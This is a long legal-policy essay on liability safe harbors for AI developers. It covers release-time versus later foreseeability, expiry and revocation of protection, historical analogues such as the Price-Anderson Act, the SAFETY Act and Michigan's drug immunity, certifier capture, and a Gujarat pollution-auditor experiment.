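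The calculation assumes that each quarter's risk is independent of the others and of the original test, which is unlikely to be exactly right. Some models may be too weak to become dangerous, while others are close to the threshold. If half of all models have a 6 percent quarterly risk and the other half have none, the average is still 3 percent at first, but the three-year total falls to about 30 percent. Risks may also be linked across models, since one new piece of agent software could make dozens of certified models dangerous in the same week. That wouldn't change the risk for any one model, but a certifier's failures would happen together. A dangerous capability does not always lead to an injury, so these figures overstate the chance that anyone will have a reason to sue.

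### Knowledge at release or knowledge when the harm occurs

Legislators have to decide whether to protect a developer that behaved reasonably given what it could have known at release, or to judge it by what it knew, or should have known, by the time somebody was hurt.

Gabriel Weil raised the problem in his 2024 commentary on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. The version he discussed exempted a developer from the bill's main safety duties if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might plausibly develop, certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping to carry out a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage. Weil objected that a developer would not violate the bill if it relied in good faith on a "reasonable, but erroneous" conclusion that its model qualified for the exemption. He thought developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even when nobody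 can prove that a specific capability was foreseeable, because they understand the risks best and should have to make sure their models are safe.

Supporters of harbors can fairly reply that a harbor fixed at release takes less away from injured people than critics say. Negligence liability depends on what a developer could have foreseen when it acted, so a developer is not liable for reasonable mistakes under negligence law either. If no sensible test would have revealed the capability, the injured person would probably lose with or without a harbor. Weil's objection is therefore partly an objection to negligence law itself, which is why he prefers strict liability.

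Whether the reply works depends on when the developer could first have discovered the danger. The table shows this for the patient in the clinic example, assuming the harbor is a complete defense with no exceptions.

| When the developer could first have discovered the danger | Ordinary negligence | Harbor fixed at release |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, through reasonable testing | The patient can argue that the developer tested carelessly | The developer is protected if its tests met the condition |
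| After release, but in time to act | The patient can argue that the developer should have responded | The developer is protected |
| Only after the injury | The developer should win | The developer is protected |

The reply is correct when the developer could not have discovered the danger until after the injury. It fails when better testing would have found the danger before release, unless the safe harbor's condition is as demanding as reasonable care. For example, a developer might allow its model 10 million tokens per hacking task even though AISI has reported that some tasks need 50 million. A jury could call that careless, but the safe harbor would still protect the developer if the statute required only that it run a hacking test.

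The research on later gains also makes more dangers foreseeable. A developer can predict that people will write new agent software that makes its model dangerous, even if it can't predict which software will do so. A developer about to release open weights can also often see from closed models what a slightly stronger model already does. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before. Under negligence law, a patient could argue that a reasonable company would have left a margin of safety. The developer could answer that if this argument always succeeded, nobody could safely release a capable open-weight model.

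### Duties that continue after release

The reply is weakest when a developer learns of a danger after release and has time to respond. In many American states, a manufacturer that discovers a serious danger in a product it has already sold must take reasonable steps to warn people, if it can reach them and the warning is likely to help. Courts are much less willing to require a recall that no regulator has ordered. How these duties apply to AI models is uncertain, since software may not count as a product.

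The developer of a closed model may owe a duty of care even if these rules do not apply, because it still runs the model. Suppose researchers show in October that new agent software lets the model break into hospital networks. The developer reads their report but changes nothing, and in December a criminal uses the model against the clinic. Without having to criticize the release, the patient can argue that a reasonable company would have blocked such requests, suspended suspicious accounts or withdrawn the model in November. A court applying negligence law would judge the inaction by what the developer knew in November, but a safe harbor fixed at release would defeat the claim.

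If 100 models faced the risks in the 3 percent example, about 34 would become dangerous within three years, 29 of them after release. In many of those 29 cases, the developer might learn about the danger in time to act. A safe harbor fixed at release would remove the threat of lawsuits just when the developer had to decide what to do.

An open-weight developer has fewer options. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recognizes how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The code encourages their developers to concentrate on adding safeguards before release, documenting the models clearly and informing the businesses that build on them. A developer that learns of a new danger can still publish a warning, stop distributing the model and ask hosting websites to remove copies. Bengio and colleagues think removal would significantly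 hinder many casual wrongdoers, though determined ones could find the model elsewhere. A warning could also prompt hospitals to fix the weaknesses that the model exploits.

These steps might not have helped the patient. The criminal may have downloaded the model long before, and the clinic may not have read the warning or had the staff to act on it. Criminals can also learn from a warning what the model can do. So a duty to act after release would probably lead to fewer successful claims against open-weight developers than against companies that run closed models.

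Supporters of a fixed date also have some good arguments. After an injury, jurors may overestimate how obvious the danger was. An open-weight developer can't control what strangers do with its model, and a small company could hardly watch every use of a five-year-old model. A rule based on what the developer actually knew might discourage developers from following new research, unless legislators also counted what they should have known. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public rankings of AI agents, research papers and code-sharing websites for new ways to increase their models' abilities. That is a modest burden for a large company, and legislators could require less of small ones.

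A compromise would protect the developer's decision to release the model but leave it liable for responding unreasonably to dangers it later knew or should have known about. The RISE Act partly addresses later dangers by setting a 30-day deadline for documenting new failures, but it does not require developers to fix or withdraw the product. Ball's exception for gross negligence might remove protection from a developer that ignored a clear warning. Illinois's SB 3444 came closest to determining protection at release, because its main condition concerned what the developer had published and done by then. Even so, its exception for recklessness could have removed protection from a company that knew its model had become dangerous and did nothing. Legislators could also make the protection expire or let a certifier revoke it, but neither change would settle how to judge conduct while the protection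 was in force.

The compromise would help people injured through closed models more than it would help the clinic's patient. An open-weight developer can do little about problems it discovers after release, so the patient's best claim is usually that the developer tested poorly or released a model too close to the danger threshold. If an inadequate test is enough for the harbor to protect the decision to release, the patient loses that claim, and a duty to respond later will seldom make up for it.

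## Whether expiry dates and revocation can keep a harbor conditional

Even a demanding safety test becomes outdated, so a safe harbor needs a way to end the protection it gave. Legislators can set an expiry date for the protection, or let a certifier, a regulator or a court revoke it. Neither method does much if old copies of a model stay protected. Two American laws, one for nuclear power and one for anti-terrorism products, have expiry dates, but nearly everything they already cover stays protected after those dates.

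### Four ways to end protection

| Repair | Who triggers it | Evidence needed | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law expires | Legislators, by not renewing it | None | The White House task force's 12-month relief |
| A certificate expires | The developer, by not qualifying again | New tests or a new audit | Original SB 813; Garcia and colleagues |
| One developer or model loses protection | The certifier | Failure to meet the certifier's requirements | Original SB 813; Ball |
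| A certifier loses its license | A government commission or official | Negligence or other failures by the certifier | Original SB 813; Ball |

AI proposals seldom include a sunset clause. Illinois's SB 3444 had no expiry date. Ball's framework and the original SB 813 put deadlines on certifiers rather than on the protection. The closest example is the 12-month relief that the White House's AI task force recommended.

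Under the original SB 813, a developer that did nothing would eventually have lost its protection because its certificate would have expired. Each certifier would have proposed how long its certificates lasted and which technical changes to a model required a new one.

Revocation depends on somebody noticing a problem, and under Ball's framework and the original SB 813, that would usually be the certifier. Under the RISE Act, protection ends automatically if a developer misses the 30-day deadline for updating documents. Exceptions for fraud or gross negligence also remove protection, but the injured person has to prove the misconduct in court.

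Removing a certifier affects all its clients at once. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument" and would reserve it for serious misconduct. SB 813 would have let California's attorney general act on several grounds, including obsolete testing methods. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill did not explain how the attorney general would monitor certifiers, apart from reading their annual reports and self-audits. A regulator may also hesitate to remove a certifier over one developer's failings when doing so would punish its careful clients too. The Federal Trade Commission did, however, remove a children's-privacy certifier in 2021.

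### The date that decides whether a copy is protected

These repairs don't normally help people who were injured before the protection ended. The exceptions for fraud and gross negligence do, because courts apply them to injuries that have already happened. An easily overlooked drafting choice determines whether the repairs help people injured later by copies that criminals downloaded earlier.

For example, a developer releases a model's weights in January 2027 and loses its protection in January 2029. In 2030, a criminal uses a copy downloaded in 2028 to attack a hospital.

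| Date that counts | Is the developer protected in 2030? |
|---|---|
| Release of the model | Yes, and it always will be |
| Download of the copy | Yes, but not for copies downloaded after January 2029 |
| Injury | No |

The original SB 813 made protection depend on whether the developer held a certificate on the date of injury. That was a weakness in the armed drone example, where the certificate was still in force. But it also meant that losing a certificate could restore liability for every later injury, even one caused by an old copy of the model. Ball does not specify which date would count.

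A rule based on the download date works badly for open-weight models. People pass copies to each other and upload them to new websites, so a victim may have no way to find out when the criminal's copy left the developer's control.

### How Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Congress feared that private companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. Unlike most AI proposals, the act also guarantees victims a large source of money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each reactor site must carry $500 million of insurance. If damages exceed that amount, the owners of all 95 large reactors would contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to $15.5 billion. A surcharge could raise this to $16.3 billion.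 After a severe release of radiation, the owners must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

After the Price-Anderson Act's expiry date, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can no longer extend coverage to new reactors, but reactors that already have coverage keep it for as long as they operate.

Christopher Hanson, then the commission's chairman, approved a draft report to Congress that lists the extensions up to 2005 (Hanson, 2021, *Notation Vote Response Sheet*). The table adds the latest extension, which runs until December 31, 2065.

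| Year | Extended to | What else Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1967 | No other change listed |
| 1965 | 1977 | Reduced the government's share of the cost as private insurance grew |
| 1975 | 1987 | Made reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, up to $5 million per reactor |
| 1988 | 2002 | Raised that limit to $63 million per reactor |
| 2003 | 2004 | No other change listed |
| 2005 | 2025 | Raised the limit to $95.8 million and added rules for small modular reactors |
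| 2024 | 2065 | Passed the extension as part of a spending act |

The Congressional Research Service counts only five extensions of the Price-Anderson Act, apparently leaving out those of 1964 and 2003. Congress has also missed deadlines for extending it. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) lists lapses between 1987 and 1988 and between 2002 and 2006.

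Some of the renewals brought real review. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. When Congress next renewed the act, in 1988, it raised each reactor's maximum contribution more than twelvefold. It also removed a time limit that could have barred claims by people who discovered their injuries more than 20 years after a serious accident, and it created a commission to study how to compensate victims of a catastrophe. The deadline forced Congress to consider the act again, though it might have made these changes anyway.

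The latest renewal is less encouraging. *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress* (Doane, 2021) recommended an extension of only ten years, as did the draft that Hanson approved, so that Congress could consider substantial changes as old reactors closed and new designs appeared. Small reactors already posed a problem. The Congressional Research Service describes a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors that would need no more than $74 million of insurance and would not contribute to the shared fund. Its total liability would be capped at $560 million, the same figure Congress chose in 1957.

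Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for 40 years, to 2065, the date set in the House version. The Senate had passed a 20-year extension in 2023 as part of a defense bill, without a public hearing, according to *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. The nuclear industry had campaigned for a long extension. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* argued that the act protects the public while encouraging private investment.

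Legislators may have concluded that the act worked. The commission had sent them a detailed report favoring renewal, and no American accident had ever exhausted the first layer of insurance. But the same draft report estimated that the worst accidents could cause between $6 billion and $57 billion in economic damage beyond the plant, which could be several times the limit. Congress will not have to reconsider that limit until most of its current members have left office.

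The time between expiry dates grew from 10 years to 15, then to about 20 and then 40. A sunset clause can therefore weaken like the conditions it is supposed to protect. One likely reason is that an industry comes to depend on its protection. Reactor owners and their suppliers told the government that they would probably leave the business if their liability were not limited. AI developers could make the same argument after ten years in a safe harbor, with far more money at stake than when the law began.

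A sunset clause still gives opponents an advantage, because supporters need a majority to keep the protection instead of opponents needing one to end it. Legislators could strengthen this advantage by limiting each renewal to, say, five years, although a later legislature could repeal the limit.

### Time limits in the SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products and services. It feared that lawsuits could ruin a company if, for example, its airport scanner missed a bomb. Under the Act, a company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to examine its product and "designate" it. If terrorists then attack, the company's liability cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department required it to carry. A second approval, called certification, gives the company a defense that can defeat claims over the product's design or missing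 warnings.

Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), a designation lasts five to eight years, but the protection continues indefinitely for everything the company sold during that time. Companies asked for designations that never expired or lasted at least ten years. The department refused because threats and insurance markets change, but pointed out that expiry would affect only future sales.

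An earlier version of the rules ended protection automatically if someone made a change that could significantly reduce a product's safety or effectiveness, unless the company had told the department and received its approval. Companies objected that a victim's lawyer could later call almost any change significant and argue that the protection had ended years before. They were especially worried about changes by customers, which they could not control. The department conceded the point in its 2006 rules, under which a change never ends protection automatically or retroactively, and changes a customer makes without the seller's consent do not affect it.

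An open-weight developer would like the same rule, since it cannot control what people do with its model either. But customers seldom buy a scanner to make it dangerous, whereas some people download a model to remove its safeguards. If a safe harbor for AI copied the 2006 rules, a developer could keep its protection even after it was widely known how to turn its model into a weapon.

The department was much more cautious about products that still needed testing. It can withdraw their protection at any time if safety concerns arise, and the protection normally lasts no more than 36 months. The protection covers only acts that occur during that period, so a later attack is not covered even if the company supplied the product earlier. This is a better model for AI than the ordinary designation, because a newly released AI system is more like a product in testing than a scanner that has been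 in use for years.

### MGM and the Las Vegas shooting

The first company to invoke the SAFETY Act in court was MGM Resorts, which had bought the protected service rather than sold it. MGM owned the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas, where a gunman fired from a room into a concert crowd on October 1, 2017, and killed 58 people. It had hired Contemporary Services Corporation, a security company whose services the Department of Homeland Security had approved under the Act. In July 2018 MGM sued victims of the shooting in federal court, seeking only a ruling that it was not liable.

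MGM relied on the department's reading of the act, under which victims can sue only the seller of an approved product, not its buyers. The Conversation pointed out that one favorable ruling could have ended about 2,500 potential claims. The ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* quotes Brian Finch, a lawyer who knows the act well, as saying that MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle". He called the lawsuit the act's first test in 15 years.

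The claim also depended on whether the shooting was an act of terrorism. Pashkoff explains in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (2018) that the statute leaves this decision to the secretary of homeland security. MGM argued that a court could decide instead. The department replied on its website that the secretary had the authority and had not made a decision.

No court resolved the argument. In October 2019 MGM announced a settlement of up to $800 million, with its insurers paying as much as $751 million, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*. The law firm, which represented MGM, notes that the two sides settled before exchanging evidence. The size of the payment suggests that MGM did not trust the act to protect it, though the risk of getting nothing may have persuaded some victims to accept less.

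The case shows a problem that expiry dates cannot solve. The security company's approval was valid, and MGM tried to use it to cover a hotel that the department had never examined. The original SB 813 would have protected buyers in a similar way. A safe harbor needs a clear list of the people it protects as well as an end date.

### Michigan's immunity for drug makers

Michigan provides the clearest American example of a liability protection that stayed in place after its condition lost most of its force. In 1995 the state passed a law that protected a drug's maker from product liability lawsuits if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and the drug and its label complied with that approval when the drug left the maker's control. When a drug met those conditions, a patient could not win by showing that the company had been careless.

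A company lost its immunity in two main cases. The first was if it had bribed an FDA official to approve the drug. The second was if it had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information it was required to give the FDA, and the agency would otherwise have rejected the drug or withdrawn its approval. The fraud exception mattered because the law depended on the FDA's judgment, and the agency relies heavily on what companies tell it.

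In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws had sued a consultant for allegedly deceiving the FDA on behalf of the screws' manufacturer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law barred such claims. The FDA has its own powers to punish fraud, and the Court thought state lawsuits would interfere with the agency's choices about when to use them. It also feared that companies would bury the agency in unnecessary documents to protect themselves.

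A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Michigan in 2004, in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories*. The plaintiff had suffered liver failure after taking the painkiller Duract. The court held that a patient could use the fraud exception only if the federal government itself had found that the company deceived the FDA. A patient could not ask a judge or jury to make that finding, and the government seldom makes it. The court could have struck down the immunity along with most of the exception, but it kept the immunity.

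Another federal appeals court disagreed two years later. In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert*, Michigan patients sued the maker of Rezulin, a diabetes drug that had left the market after reports of liver failure. The court reasoned that the patients in *Buckman* had sued over the alleged fraud itself, while the Michigan patients were bringing ordinary claims about a dangerous drug and needed evidence of fraud only to overcome the company's defense. It let their lawsuits continue. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but split four to four in 2008, which left the ruling in place but didn't settle the question for other courts.

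Desiano is more faithful to what Michigan's legislators agreed to, since they granted the immunity and its exceptions together. But Garcia came from the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, so most patients who sued in federal court there faced the stricter rule. Two people with the same injury from the same drug could get different results depending on which court heard their cases.

The protection kept some conditions. A company still needed FDA approval and a compliant label, and the federal government could still find that it had committed fraud. But after 2004, a company that had deceived the FDA could usually keep its immunity unless the FDA itself exposed the deception, even though the wording of the exception had not changed. Critics of AI safe harbors can fairly cite this as the kind of weakening they predict, although it came from judges interpreting federal law rather than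 from box-checking or lax certifiers.

Michigan's law also gave immunity from the start to a company that had told the FDA everything, even if a careful company would have warned patients sooner. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, 28 years after passing it. A ten-year sunset clause would have forced a vote soon after Garcia, though the history of the Price-Anderson Act suggests that legislators might have renewed the immunity anyway.

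A state safe harbor for AI could run into the same problem if it relied on a federal agency's judgment. SB 3444, for example, let a developer qualify by signing an agreement with a federal agency that would evaluate its models. If the developer then deceived the agency, a court might hold that only the federal government could act on the deception. A state would probably avoid this by using its own certifiers, since a developer that lied to them would not be deceiving a federal agency. Congress could avoid it by writing the exception into federal law, as it did in the SAFETY Act. But the department's rules under that act require "clear and convincing evidence" of fraud or willful misconduct, a higher standard of proof than victims must meet in an ordinary lawsuit.

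Legislators could also state that the protection ends if a court strikes down or narrows its exceptions. Developers would then have a reason to defend the exceptions in court, whereas drug makers in Michigan gained by attacking the exceptions to their own protection.

### Revocation after people have copied the weights

A certifier that revokes an open-weight model's protection lets people injured afterwards sue the developer, but it cannot remove copies of the model from criminals' computers. Plaintiffs would still have to prove negligence, but they could now argue that the developer had tested the model poorly or should never have released it.

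The prospect of such lawsuits can affect what a developer does before release. Suppose people will use copies of a model for five years, and the developer would expect to pay $4 million a year for the resulting harm under ordinary negligence law. Spending another $3 million on testing and repairs would halve that cost. The developer thinks it has a 40 percent chance of losing its protection after two years. The table also assumes that a quarter of the harm in the last three years would come from copies downloaded after the revocation.

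| Rule | Expected savings from the extra work | Is it worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | $10 million | Yes |
| Permanent protection | $0 | No |
| Revocation affects only later downloads | $600,000 | No |
| Revocation affects all later injuries | $2.4 million | No |
| The same, but the extra work cuts the chance of revocation to 10 percent | $4.2 million | Yes |

The date of injury matters a great deal in this example, but the developer does the extra work only if that work also makes revocation less likely. It would if the certifier revoked protection because a model had proved dangerous. If the certifier revoked it only for missing documents, the developer could protect itself more cheaply by hiring someone to complete them.

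Revocation is least useful against a single disaster. If a criminal uses a model to attack 200 hospitals on one day, the certifier will probably revoke the developer's protection the next week, after most of the harm has happened. The patients in those hospitals would have no claim against the developer unless an exception for gross negligence or fraud applied. A developer that worried mainly about one enormous lawsuit would therefore have little to fear from revocation. Revocation needs to come with an exception that covers injuries from before the revocation, at least when the developer knew about the danger or concealed it.

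The same rule is harsher on open-weight developers. A company that runs a closed model can shut it down on the day it loses protection and prevent nearly all further harm, but an open-weight developer remains exposed for years to lawsuits over copies it cannot recall. Supporters of open models could reasonably call this unfair, particularly if the danger came from software that nobody could have predicted. The developer should still win such a case under negligence law, but the cost of its defense could be serious for a university or a small company.

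Expiring certificates don't depend on someone noticing a danger and acting on it. In the earlier calculation, the chance that a model had a dangerous capability reached 34 percent after three years. If the developer had to retest the model every year, and each test brought the chance back to 5 percent, the chance would never exceed 16 percent while the model was protected. Models that failed would lose their protection.

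Annual retesting becomes more expensive as models accumulate. A developer that releases four open-weight models a year would have 20 to retest after five years. At $500,000 each, it would pay $10 million a year, mostly for models that no longer benefit it. It might let the old certificates lapse and accept the risk of lawsuits, or stop releasing weights. Certifiers could reduce the cost by testing only the most capable models each year and exempting those that fall far below a dangerous level.

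### Whether uncertain protection would attract developers

Supporters of safe harbors object that developers will not pay for protection they might lose. The Department of Homeland Security accepted a version of this argument in 2006, when it wrote that "undependable or uncertain liability protections" would not encourage companies to deploy their products. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2021), whose members benefit from protection against nuclear liability, warned that contractors would be much less likely to do essential work for the Department of Energy without it. But that warning concerned having no protection at all, not having protection that might be lost.

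Companies joined the SAFETY Act program while its protection was uncertain. The department approved only six products and services in the first 16 months, but 68 more in the next 14. The strict rule on automatic termination, which companies called a "grave concern", was in force throughout. The department attributed the increase to faster procedures. More companies might have applied if the rule had been less strict.

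The earlier example of a developer that could pay $4 million for certification and save $9 million through full protection also supports this conclusion. Certification is still worth buying if the chance of keeping that protection is above about 44 percent. In the same example, a permanent presumption of due care was not worth buying. A strong protection that a certifier can revoke may therefore attract more developers than a weak permanent one.

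This comparison leaves out the developer's dislike of sudden losses. An open-weight developer could lose protection for several years of releases in one decision, perhaps because its certifier had failed to supervise another developer. Investors and insurers might treat that risk as worse than a steady stream of lawsuits. Even a careful developer would find it especially hard to control whether its certifier is removed. Legislators could end protection immediately for the developer that broke the rules, but keep the certifier's other clients protected for a few months while they find a new certifier.

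Legislators can reduce the uncertainty without making the protection permanent by listing the reasons for revocation in advance, requiring written notice and allowing a quick appeal. They should be more careful with deadlines that favor the developer. Under the 2006 rules, if a company reports a significant change to its product and the department takes no action within 60 days, the company keeps its protection for the changed product. Under the same rule, an AI developer could keep its protection after a dangerous change because the certifier was too busy to review it in time.

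## Who controls the conditions, and whether independent audit is an answer

Expiry dates, revocation and annual retesting protect the public only if the people who test AI models are willing to fail them. Developers may capture a certifier that depends on their fees, so that it renews certificates it should refuse. They may also capture the standard by writing it themselves, which may leave even a strict certifier with no grounds to refuse a certificate.

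Developers could capture a safe harbor by writing its standard, paying its certifiers, or choosing the most lenient certifier. Independent audit, the usual proposed remedy, can make certifiers more honest, but an honest auditor who applies a weak standard will still pass a dangerous model that meets it.

### Who writes the standard

Two safe harbors were apparently designed with help from organizations that expected to benefit from them. OpenAI helped with Illinois's SB 3444, it appears, and Fathom with California's SB 813. Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify, and that it was one of them. A coalition of advocacy groups doubted that any American organization besides Fathom could meet the bill's requirements.

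The original SB 813 would also have let certifiers set much of the standard. Each would have written its own plan for judging developers, and the attorney general could have approved or rejected the plan but not changed it. The coalition read the bill as forcing the attorney general to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough. If developers are its customers, a certifier gains from conditions they find easy to meet, even though it is not an AI developer itself.

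Companies can also influence a standard without drafting it. Kevin Wei and three coauthors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said companies gain influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These interviews reflect experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies have obtained weaker rules.

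### The complaint that industry has too little influence

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce made the opposite complaint about SB 813. TechNet told the Senate committee that "overly academic" standards might emphasize published documents and overlook internal practices such as risk testing and product-specific safeguards. It wanted California to rely on established standards organizations, as the state's air-quality and motor-vehicle agencies had done. The Chamber feared that certifiers without industry members would not understand how to apply their requirements at scale.

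Developers know things about testing large models that few outsiders do, and a standard written without that knowledge could easily encourage box-checking. Legislators partly agreed. The June 2026 version of SB 813 reserved two of the seven seats on its standards commission for businesses that develop or deploy AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A later amendment required the commission to consult such businesses where appropriate.

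The Chamber still objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It argued that standards organizations, by contrast, bring together thousands of experts over many years. But a standard that takes years to write may be obsolete by the time it is published.

Developers can supply technical knowledge without having the final vote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nonprofit board to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for the auditors of public companies after the Enron accounting scandal. Many of the board's members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and a government would approve its standards. The paper's contributors show how small this field is. They include staff of organizations that evaluate AI models, one person from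 Fathom, and both Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about how much liability developers should face. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

### Who pays the certifier and who chooses it

Under the original SB 813, the attorney general would have considered whether a certifier was independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no minimum level of independence. Each certifier would have audited its own board, resources and funding every year. The April 2025 amendments called for conflict-of-interest rules, including reports on certifiers' directors, donors and revenue from certification, though such reports would not remove any conflicts they revealed.

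Organizations that evaluate AI models already face this conflict. Brundage and colleagues explain that they depend on developers for access to unreleased models and sometimes for money. Developers usually negotiate a confidential contract with each evaluator and can influence when the tests take place, what they cover and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may be denied access to the developer's next model.

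There are also too few leading developers for a certifier to spread its income widely. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their annual fees. A certifier with five equal clients would receive 20 percent of its fees from each. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they own.

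Competition among certifiers is a separate problem. The Senate committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. This could happen even if a public fund paid every certifier the same fee, because developers could still choose one that seldom refused anyone. Ball proposes that a commission revoke the licenses of lax certifiers, but the commission would first have to discover which ones were lax.

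### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's pollution board. Gujarat's High Court created the system with several safeguards. The board recertifies auditors every two years and can disqualify those who file inaccurate reports, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

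These safeguards did not work. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around two large cities and randomly chose about half for new rules, which had four parts:

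1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that re-checks happened but not where.
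4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors beforehand that they might. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

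| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just under the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Re-check readings for soot and dust that fell just under the limit | 19 percent | 14 percent |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the re-checks found that 59 percent did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came at least partly from better incentives, not just from hiring more honest auditors.

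Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The overall drop and the drop in water pollution were statistically significant, but the smaller drop in air pollution was not. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

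The dirtiest factories probably improved most because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the board had disconnected the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Without such penalties, honest reports might have changed little.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomized that change. They expected the parts to reinforce each other. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe the auditor assigned to it, and without random assignment, an auditor could still attract clients by being known as lenient.

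### Applying the results to AI certifiers

The Gujarat experiment gives critics good reason to distrust certifiers that developers choose and pay, and gives supporters evidence that private auditors can be fairly honest under better rules. But an AI safety audit is much harder to check than a pollution reading. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the colleges could repeat the measurements with the same technology. Audits of the most advanced AI models have no generally accepted criteria, and two honest teams may disagree because one is better at drawing out what a model can do.

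Random assignment matters more when re-checks can miss bad approvals. Suppose a certifier expects $1 million in future profit from a developer if it approves the developer's model, and nothing if it refuses. If it is caught approving a bad model, it loses its license, which would cost it $8 million. If a second team re-checks one approval in five and always recognizes a bad one, a false approval has an expected cost of $1.6 million, so the certifier does better by refusing. If the second team recognizes only half of the bad approvals, the expected cost falls to $800,000, and the false approval is profitable. With random assignment, the developer cannot reward the certifier with more work, so the certifier has little to gain from a false approval unless the developer bribes it.

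Anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the certifier's tests, so an outside researcher could expose a false approval without the developer's permission. To check a certifier's work on a closed model as thoroughly, the researcher would need access to the model's less restricted versions and the developer's internal records.

### A children's privacy program run by private certifiers

American children's privacy law already has a safe harbor run by private certifiers. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites to get parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. A website operator that joins a private program approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may receive more favorable treatment from regulators. The program must protect children at least as well as the federal rule does, assess its members effectively and independently,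 and give them effective incentives to comply.

Certifiers did not always enforce these conditions. TRUSTe, which ran one of these programs and sold other privacy seals, promised to recertify its clients every year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The allegation concerned its privacy seals generally, so many of the lapses may not have involved children's websites.

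TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed recertification. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges TRUSTe's Certified Privacy Seals Misled Consumers*, the proposed settlement also required the company to give the FTC detailed information about its children's program each year and keep comprehensive records for ten years. The final order, which the FTC (2015) announced the following March, banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certified companies, but TRUSTe continued to certify them.

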